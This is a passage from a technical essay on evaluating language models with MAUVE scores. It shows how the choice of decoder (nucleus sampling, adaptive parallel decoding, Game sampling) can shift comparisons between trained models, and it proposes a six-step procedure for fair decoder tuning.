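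Their own results on news text support the same conclusion. The second decoder in the table, adaptive parallel decoding, checks proposed tokens with a small autoregressive model.

| Model | MAUVE, standard sampling | MAUVE, adaptive parallel decoding |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 0.179 | 0.203 |
| MDLM with Gumbel Distillation | 0.264 | 0.255 |
| Gain from Gumbel Distillation | 0.085 | 0.052 |

The new decoder raised one model's score, lowered the other's, and cut the apparent benefit of the training method by more than a third.

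The claim is more convincing if it means that decoder settings can't make bad text score well. Greedy decoding gives GPT-2 XL a MAUVE score of 0.016. Too much truncation also lowers MAUVE. On stories, Pillutla and colleagues measured 0.905 for GPT-2 Medium with ancestral sampling, 0.920 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, and 0.887 at p = 0.9. In their human evaluation, raters preferred nucleus samples to ancestral ones for all four sizes of GPT-2, so the higher MAUVE scores went with better text.

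*Decoding Game* (2024) found a similar limit with its own decoder, Game sampling. Lowering one of its settings reduced perplexity but increased repetition and lowered MAUVE scores. In a comparison of seven decoders on six language models, Game sampling had the highest MAUVE score on four models, nucleus sampling on GPT-2 Large, and a third method on Llama-2-7B. Since the best decoder varies by model, any single decoder will favor some models over others.

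Researchers can legitimately tune a decoder, but a comparison between models is unfair if they tune the decoder for one model, use the default decoder for the other, and then credit the difference in scores to training.

### A procedure for comparing trained models

1. Report ancestral results first. Use the same prefixes, length limit and numerical precision for every model.
2. Split the human texts into a development set for choosing decoder settings and a test set for the final scores. Each needs enough texts for a stable MAUVE score.
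3. Try the same decoders and the same range of settings on every model, with the same number of runs. Include p = 1, and extend the range if a model's best setting is at either end. Count training settings as part of the tuning effort. In the MixCE experiments, both objectives had eight thresholds to choose from, but MixCE also had eight possible mixing weights.
4. Choose each model's setting on the development set, then generate new continuations for the test set. Reporting the best development score would flatter a model. If eight settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.014 too high on average. That is as large as MixCE's average lead after tuning.
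5. Publish the scores for all the settings along with the chosen one. For diffusion models, give the number of steps as well, and compare perplexities over a range of entropies that includes the human average.
6. Ask raters to compare the models under both decoders. If the new model wins only after tuning, as model A does in the ferry example, it has probably learned the likely words better but has a noisier tail.
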